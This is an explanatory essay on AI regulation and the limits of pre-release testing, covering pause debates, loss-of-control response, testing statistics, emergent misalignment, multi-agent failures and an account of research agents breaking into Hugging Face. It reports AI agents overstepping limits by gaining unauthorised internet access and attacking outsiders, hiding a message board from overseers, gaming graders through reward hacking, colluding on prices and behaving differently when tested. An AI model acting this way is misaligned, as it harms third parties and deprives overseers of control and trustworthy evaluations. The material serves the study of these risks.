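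His proposals also involve a good deal of responding to problems as they arise. Companies would report incidents, and evaluators would monitor what happened inside the companies. He also wants existing liability law to remain in force, because he does not think either regulation or liability is enough alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

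### The case for not building such systems yet

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt frontier AI development. They think neither advance controls nor response after release would currently make superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) safe. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them part by part, and so cannot trace failures as NASA's engineers did. They believe that once a superintelligence opposed humanity, people would already have lost.

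Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are nowhere near being able to get the design right the first time. They compare the companies to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury is the poison. NASA, by contrast, could learn enough from one disaster, Apollo 1, to repair the spacecraft, because it already almost worked.

Yudkowsky and Soares differ most clearly from Amodei over a model that passes every test. Under his proposals, its developer could normally go ahead, perhaps after a wait. They would still object if the model brought superintelligence closer, because they want a well-developed theory of how such systems work before anybody takes the risk. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, shares some of their doubts. He complains that Amodei claims careful work can make the risks very small without arguing for it.

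Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all at MIRI, describe how a halt might work in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research towards superintelligence, while people kept access to current, safe applications. Because the parties do not trust each other, they would have to verify each other's compliance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

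A ban would therefore need monitoring and a plan for violations, although inspectors would watch developers rather than a released system. That may be easier in one respect, because inspectors could step in before the dangerous system existed, but they would still have to find a secret project in time.

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. If a system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a year of research would reduce this to 3%, waiting a year removes two-fifths of the risk, but if researchers learn nothing in that year, waiting only postpones the 5% risk. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by asking for a halt with no fixed end, but then society gives up the benefits for longer. Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is.

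### Whether smaller failures give enough warning

A common reply is that smaller failures will come first, while people can still learn from them. Amodei treats the Hugging Face break-in as a warning. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

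There is some reason to expect such warnings. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum post, notes that developers frequently retrain and replace their models, which makes it less clear that any one system could pursue a long-term plan. A system that could not hide its aims for long might reveal them while it was still weak.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any warning would come from a weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say they had to hurry to build better defences. In *The Lemoine Effect*, also from the book's supplement, they argue that researchers have already got used to AI systems deceiving people or trying to escape, because the first cases were small and unimpressive.

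The events of 2026 count partly against this view. The Hugging Face break-in helped convince the head of a leading AI company that the whole industry should slow down. But people outside the industry can easily dismiss an incident that hurt nobody, and Stanton reported in November that American legislation had largely stalled. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a useful warning should come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and be unexpected. It may take a disaster to make a strong impression, and by then it may be too late.

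Even a large disaster might not change sceptics' minds much. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a forum post from 2024, cites a study which found that sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25% if AI killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion of damage. The increase may be small because the sceptics expected the public to react strongly and so reduce the danger.

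Russell expects a strong public reaction. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that COVID-19 did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists had not ruled out a laboratory leak as its source. They conclude that a warning helps only if people have already decided what to do about it.

### Detecting and containing a loss of control

Bollinger and colleagues reviewed research and interviewed 14 specialists to find out whether existing institutions could detect a loss of control. They conclude that current frameworks do not fit the problem. Regulation that sorts systems by risk assumes that people can foresee the harms. Other frameworks add checks at each stage of a system's life and improve them through experience, but a loss of control may not be reversible.

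They nevertheless recommend more monitoring, by an international network independent of AI companies. This is consistent with their view that response comes too late for the worst harms, because they think control can be lost gradually. As an agent proves useful, its operators may check its work less carefully and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Monitors could notice this before it became permanent. They could also look for conversations in which a model deceives its user, or for unexpected traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most advanced models.

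The weak point is detection. Bollinger and colleagues accept that a monitoring system can find only what its designers have set it to look for, and that a very capable AI might imitate normal activity. They also had no confirmed case of loss of control to test their methods on.

If monitors do find a problem, governments may not know how to respond. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on what counts as such an incident, require incidents to be reported, and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. They also want developers to decide in advance who will raise the alarm, and to hold regular exercises.

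Preparation can make a large difference when harm grows quickly. Suppose ten copies of an agent escape onto the internet and their number doubles every six hours. Monitors notice after 12 hours, when there are 40. If officials then spend two days working out who has the authority to act, there will be 10,240 copies by the time they respond. If they have rehearsed and can act within six hours, there will be 80. A team that can remove 1,000 copies could remove them all only in the second case.

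But if the monitors take 60 hours to notice, there are already 10,240 copies and the rehearsals no longer help. Somani and colleagues similarly warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anybody detects the risk.

Governments can prepare for an emergency without knowing its exact form or timing. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) draw on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts already do this. RAND has run exercises in which participants act as the US president's senior security advisers in an AI crisis. In China, a national technical committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

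Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for acting after an AI system has begun operating outside human control. It covers containing the system, neutralising the threat, and preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand the damage. He uses a definition of loss of control that includes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. Preparation is valuable in the first kind of case. In the second, it can help only by stopping the event before control becomes impossible to regain.

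### Hazards that a gate misses

A test before release can stop a dangerous system only if somebody has thought to test for the danger. Amodei's tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. The two hospital agents that bring surgery to a halt could pass all of them. His waiting period and limits on pace rely less on foresight, because they slow down a model whatever its faults, but somebody still has to use the extra time to look for problems.

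If a regulator instead required proof that no serious hazard exists, no general-purpose model could pass, and the rule would amount to the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want. If the regulator accepted weaker evidence, it might miss some hazards.

Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, who spoke at the same conference as Russell, called the evidence from current tests "thin". She warned that agents may behave differently when they detect a test, and wants monitoring and incident reports to continue after release. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, advised companies to base how closely they monitor an agent on the stakes of its task, its access and whether people can reverse its actions. When an action is irreversible, even the closest monitoring will help only if somebody can stop the agent before it acts.

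## How much testing before release can find

Elham Tabassi's doubts about the evidence from current tests have a statistical basis. Although one failed test proves that a system can fail, many passed tests prove only that failures are not very common. The highest failure rate consistent with those passes depends mainly on the number of tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

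(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to establish that.

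The developer would need 300 million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure a day. Whether that much testing is worthwhile depends on the harm each failure would do. People might put up with 30,000 clumsy translations a day, but not with 30,000 wrong doses of insulin. Even a limit of one a day would be too high for a failure that could kill millions of people.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that testers recognise every failure. If the 10,000 tests are rewordings of the same 100 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, which would put the limit closer to 3% than to 0.03%. If the software that marks the answers misses half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

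The kind of mathematical proof that Dalrymple and colleagues want would avoid this problem. But nobody can yet produce one for the general behaviour of a large language model, so developers have to rely on samples of that behaviour.

### When use differs from the tests

The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use. One example is the bank whose fraud detector blocked holidaymakers' cards after an airline opened a new route. Suppose the detector wrongly blocks every payment from the new destination, and these make up one in 10,000 payments in the bank's records. A test on 10,000 payments from the records then has a 37% chance of including none of them, so the detector could easily pass without an error. The bank would then conclude that at most 0.03% of payments could go wrong.

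When the route opens, payments from the destination rise to one in 100, and the failure rate rises to 1%, which is 33 times the supposed maximum. That maximum applied only to the mix of payments in the records, so it no longer holds, even though the bank's arithmetic was correct and the detector has not changed. More tests on the same records could not have shown how the new route would change the mix.

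Developers of general-purpose AI often do not know what mix of inputs it will receive. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, especially for systems whose abilities depend on how people prompt them and which tools they connect. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for inputs that make the system fail. A flaw that affects one question in a billion matters little if users choose questions at random, but it matters a great deal if somebody finds that question and publishes it.

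### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Researchers have tried to get more information out of each test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the mathematics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Their method, which relies on extreme value theory, has four steps:

1. For each test question, measure the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer, rather than checking a single answer. A question that receives a safe answer today may have a 1% chance of a harmful one tomorrow.
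2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as the risk rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. The theory predicts that these points will lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to estimate the score of the worst question in a much larger set.

If the line has slope *a* and intercept *b*, one question in *n* scores above −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. The invented figures below show what this can mean in practice.

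| Questions | Highest score | Chance that the worst question gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100, tested | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000, tested | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000, forecast | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000, forecast | −0.5 | 19% |

If a developer asked each of the 1,000 test questions once, the worst question would probably not produce a harmful answer. The forecast would still be that a set of 100,000 questions is likely to include one that produces a harmful answer about a fifth of the time it is asked.

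Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to get instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 questions, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The forecast risk of the worst question was within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000, the figure was 86%. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

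A factor of ten is a wide margin. A forecast of 1% counts as a success even if the true value is 0.1% or 10%. But such a forecast is much better than no information, and a developer could use it to decide which behaviour to fix before release.

The method makes two assumptions that matter for emergent risks: test questions come from the same source as real ones, and somebody has specified the harmful behaviour beforehand. A developer who forecasts how often a model will explain how to make chlorine gas learns nothing about a harm that nobody has specified. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, whereas a popular model may answer billions a day.

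Two studies from 2026 followed up this work, one reducing the computation the measurements need and the other finding where the forecasts fail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed that checking one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models that their developers had trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74% of them.

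Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues instead altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected for the alteration. Suppose half the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the original model's failure rate is about one in 10,000. The method could estimate a rate this low from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have a 95% chance of containing no failures. But it requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers often lack.

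Angell and colleagues also had another model reword the requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. In one case, the rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%. Testers may therefore learn very little about one wording from a good estimate for another.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used Jones and colleagues' forecasting method to estimate how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word when given real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic. For all eleven models, the forecasts were too low for the worst prompt. They can be badly wrong when real use includes a rare kind of prompt missing from the test set, because the forecast is then based only on the common kinds. If a model's behaviour on common prompts contains little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting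 method can supply that information.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, the training cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. The idea is promising, but they have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model could learn to get better scores without becoming safer.

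### Surprises from training data

Developers could also try to predict a model's behaviour from its training data, but one result suggests that they are not yet good at this. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code. In each example, the reply to a user's request was code with a security flaw that the reply did not mention.

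The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that they had fixed beforehand, the rate was about 6%.

The misaligned answers almost disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure examples for a security class. The flawed code alone therefore did not cause the misalignment. A reviewer who checked only the code for dangerous content would have found the two datasets equally worrying, although they had very different effects.

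A failure rate of 20% is easy to find if somebody asks the right kind of question, but a developer who had trained a model on code would test its code and might never ask it about the future of humanity. In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. About half of the model's answers to the selected questions were misaligned when the phrase was present, compared with fewer than 0.1% when it was absent. Thousands of ordinary tests could therefore miss the problem.

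Later experiments showed that training on other harmful data, not just insecure code, can cause misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Even a model with half a billion parameters became misaligned.

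A study by Anthropic researchers, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), used training closer to what companies use for their products. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. If the developer had tested it only in conversation, the safety training would have appeared to work.

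These experiments are evidence against the idea that developers can foresee a model's character from its training data. But researchers found all of these failures in laboratories, so the experiments do not show that such failures must stay hidden until release. Now that the effect is known, any developer can test for it. It is much harder to tell whether there are similar effects that nobody has thought to look for.

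### Models that recognise tests

AI models sometimes behave better because they are being tested, so test results can fail to predict how they will behave in later use, even if the questions are perfectly chosen. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning showed more awareness of being in a test, and more when it showed less.

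The best-documented recent case began with a serious failure during a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how dangerous leading models could be by giving them hacking challenges. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, working on a challenge with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards, had targeted people outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

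Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Finding a failure this common does not require a large test, but someone who ran the challenge only three times would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's full study of the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they asked the model directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. When they let it continue the task from the same summary without asking first, it attacked in every run they observed.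 Even with an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm real people. Asking a model what it would do can therefore give a false picture of what it does, much as the chat tests did in Anthropic's earlier study.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how widespread the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% of runs or fewer, and one of them, Opus 5.5, never did.

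The fall from 60% to almost nothing may reflect a real improvement. But the newer models also noted far more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test.

Recognising a test can also worsen behaviour, since a model that correctly concludes that its targets are simulated may attack them more readily than it would attack real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also described its real targets as simulated.

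A clean result may also reflect a lack of skill. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reasons given in its reasoning were practical obstacles, rather than harm or the limits of the task. Its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, tried at rates of 7% and 32%. A developer that relied on GPT-5.5's clean record to plan tests of the next model would have been too optimistic.

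The incident leaves testers choosing between real internet access, which makes a test more realistic but lets a failure affect real people, and a sealed simulation, which is safer but may be recognised by a capable model. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests. That is sensible after what happened, but it makes convincing simulations more important.

### Replaying real conversations

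OpenAI has tried to make tests more representative and harder for models to recognize as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. This let them count how often the new model misbehaved in realistic situations before its release.

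They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they recorded their predictions before seeing the outcome. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Such replays might have caught the excessive flattery in ChatGPT's April 2025 update, which OpenAI's usual pre-release tests had missed.

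Outside testers can't normally see private conversations, but OpenAI reports that they can make surprisingly accurate predictions using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A regulator could therefore use the method without relying entirely on the developer's own figures.

By the rule of three, a model that made no serious mistake in 1.3 million replayed conversations could still have a failure rate as high as 2.3 in a million, or 230 failures a day at 100 million uses. That is far fewer than 30,000. But the replayed conversations come from people using an older model, and users may trust a better one with different tasks. Replaying separate conversations also cannot reveal failures that arise only when many agents interact.

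### Waymo's record and the freeway closures

Driverless cars show how much can stay hidden even after extensive experience. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

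On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. One car also tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries.

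Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five operating areas that had them, out of 13 in total (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It was the second such pause of the year. Tests with trained specialists and rides on city streets continued (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026). By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

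The good safety record and the ban are compatible. Suppose one mile in 100,000 includes a freeway closure, and the cars wrongly enter one closure in ten. In 270 million miles they would meet 2,700 closures and enter 270. If they hit nobody, the crash figures would not change, although a single car driving into a road crew could kill several people. An average over all miles mostly reflects ordinary driving, but these were edge cases in which cones or a police car temporarily changed the rules of the road.

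Even for deaths, 270 million miles is a fairly small sample. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers (1.09 per 100 million miles). The rule of three gives the same figure. No company could drive that far before releasing its cars, so some of the evidence about rare crashes has to come from use after release.

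The case supports combining tests with response after release more than banning driverless cars. If regulators had demanded proof that the cars could handle every road closure, they might have delayed a service that appears to prevent many injuries. But the evidence of fewer injuries was not a good reason to ignore the trouble with closures. The department knew from the incidents where the problem was, so it could restrict the cars on freeways and leave the rest of the service running.

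### Drugs after approval

Medicine has a longer record of measuring what tests miss. In the United States, a company must test a new drug in clinical trials before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new label warnings of the most serious type, and public safety announcements by the FDA.

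Of the 222 drugs, 71 (32%) had at least one such event. The 123 events were three withdrawals, 61 serious warnings and 59 announcements. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Events were about twice as common among drugs the FDA approved through a faster route, using indirect signs of benefit, and among those it approved close to its deadline for a decision. The faster route is for serious diseases, and the drugs may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that haste caused the problems.

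The size of the trials explains part of the result. Most of the main trials used to approve drugs include fewer than 1,000 patients. If a drug damages the liver of one patient in 2,000, a trial of 1,000 has a 61% chance of finding no case. Once a million people take the drug, about 500 of them will have liver damage from it.

The figures can support opposite conclusions about testing. Nearly a third of the drugs had a significant problem that the trials had not settled, which is a strong reason to keep monitoring drugs after approval. But the FDA withdrew only three of the 222, so for most of the drugs with problems, doctors and patients could respond to the new information by changing how they used the drug. The count includes only problems that somebody found, and it does not measure how many dangerous drugs the trials kept off the market.

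The comparison with AI is imperfect because AI is harder to test and correct in some ways and easier in others. A developer can run a million tests in less time than a hospital needs to recruit its first patients, and can change a model on its own servers for every user at once. A drug company has to contact doctors and pharmacies to withdraw a drug, and cannot recall doses that patients have already taken.

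In other ways the drug figures are probably too reassuring as a guide to AI. Doctors usually introduce a new drug gradually, while an AI company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people within days. One flaw in a widely used model can affect thousands of organisations at once, whereas a drug's side effects appear in one patient at a time. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, but a patient's liver processes a drug the same way inside or outside a trial. People may spend months searching for ways to make a model fail, and drugs face no similar search. A tablet's ingredients stay the same after approval, but a company can give a model new instructions or connect it to new tools the day after the tests end.

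## Risks that arise when AI agents interact

A company can also connect a model to other AI agents, and the group may behave differently from any agent in it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers were testing AI systems in isolation although the systems would soon interact. For example, testing the hospital's scheduling agent alone would have shown that it sensibly postponed operations when blood was short, but not that it and the ordering agent could together halt surgery.

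Testing every combination of agents quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. A company with 20 different agents needs 20 tests to try each one alone, 190 to try every pair and 1,140 to try every group of three. Trying every possible group would take more than a million tests, even with only one copy of each agent.

Hammond and colleagues describe three ways groups of AI agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals may clash (conflict), and agents may cooperate when people want them to compete (collusion). Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments that produced all three.

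When 80 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 tried to build a computer game together, they proposed 980 changes to the shared code. Few made it into the game, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them.

To study conflict, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It ran this test 120 times for each model. All the models it tested began sabotaging their rivals. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, but most runs with two older models either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. Each agent was carrying out its user's instructions, and a test with only one agent would have revealed no conflict.

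In the collusion experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, and each had to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private messages, they read each other's public listings and matched prices to the penny.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. Each agent sent requests very frequently to get its own jobs in. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Together, the agents made the system almost useless, although one agent doing this would only have been a nuisance.

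### The same model alone and in a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model working alone with a team of agents running the same model. In each of the 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour. Ten were requests for business advice, based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. The other two were requests for software, one program to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

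The researchers ran each advice task 15 times and each software task 50 times, mainly with Claude Opus 4.1. They scored the advice on its business value and on how well it followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. The software's ethics score depended on how much misinformation it recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed.

In a blog post, Shen and colleagues describe a task in which a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. The lone model refused to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory, and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. It scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and scored 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business.

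On average across the tasks, teams did better than the lone model on business and worse on ethics, partly because the lone model refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But leaving out the refusals only reduced the ethics gap on the advice tasks from 2.92 to 2.27 points, on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters also judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the lone model's proposals 0.72 for ethics on average and the teams' 0.38.

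Dividing the work explains much of the difference. An agent that only prepares financial projections may never consider whether the loan is fair. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored the concerns and later stopped writing to the agents who had raised them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to approve a colleague's work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

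A newer model, Opus 4.5, almost closed the ethics gap on the sepsis task and on the advice tasks, where the gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale. On the news task the gap stayed at 0.14. GPT-4.1 showed no general gap because it scored poorly for ethics both alone and in a team. Better training of individual agents can therefore make a team safer, but developers have to test the team to find out whether it has. The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so their results do not show how often teams misbehave in ordinary work.

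### How far people can predict a group

These experiments all took place in test settings, so developers can discover some group failures before release. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to test much larger groups. A model writes down a strategy for situations in which its own interest conflicts with the group's, then turns the strategy into a program. Developers can read the program and reject it before anyone uses it. When the researchers let successful strategies spread through larger groups, selfish ones came to dominate and the groups as a whole did badly.

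It may be possible to predict a group's behaviour from tests of one agent. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated a social network of 1,000 agents. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. They also asked a single agent the same question 200 times for each combination of numbers.

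Whether the agent shared a post depended on the number of accounts as well as the proportion that had shared it. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared the post, the agent did so at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Forecasts that ignored the number of accounts were wrong about how far posts would spread, while those that included it closely matched the full simulation, even in predicting when a post would suddenly reach most of the network.

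This is evidence that a group's behaviour can sometimes be inferred from its parts, which some supporters of complexity theory come close to denying. But the tester has to know which circumstances affect the agent. Baumann and Starnini's agents had no memory and only answered yes or no. Agents that work for days and can write anything to each other could influence one another in far more ways.

### The Hugging Face break-in

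In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Its agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and OpenAI meant to keep most of the agents from contacting each other, but they shared an internal server from which they could download software. OpenAI describes what happened next in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

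On 12 May, an agent needed a file that was missing from its task, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and left their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access at about this time, but the leaders who handled the later incidents did not know about the message board.

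On 26 June, agents took control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They also saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents' heavy use crashed the server on 4 July. Engineers then discovered that agents had taken it over. They closed the weaknesses they knew about, cancelled the agents' access and rebuilt the server, which also erased the messages. The leaders still did not understand how important the messages were. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

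OpenAI let METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research study the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. On 10 July, one agent found publicly visible login details for Hugging Face accounts online and shared them with the others.

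The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, with about 700 taking part. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, still unaware of its role, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

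OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity on 19 July, the day agents gained control of part of the company's research systems. Staff linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first spoke publicly about the May messages at a security conference in August.

### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible to complete legitimately. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. OpenAI also let some agents reason for much longer than its products allow. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the board.

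OpenAI had not enabled cooperation between these agents, but it trains models to work in teams using an official messaging tool. It believes they carried the habit over to situations without the tool. During one training run that helped produce the main model in the attack, serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common. Training also rewarded some cheating. One agent, whose task was to recreate a program without seeing it, broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score.

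The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool the grading software, rather than to steal answers. METR found that within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. But they expected the software to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the software did not make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

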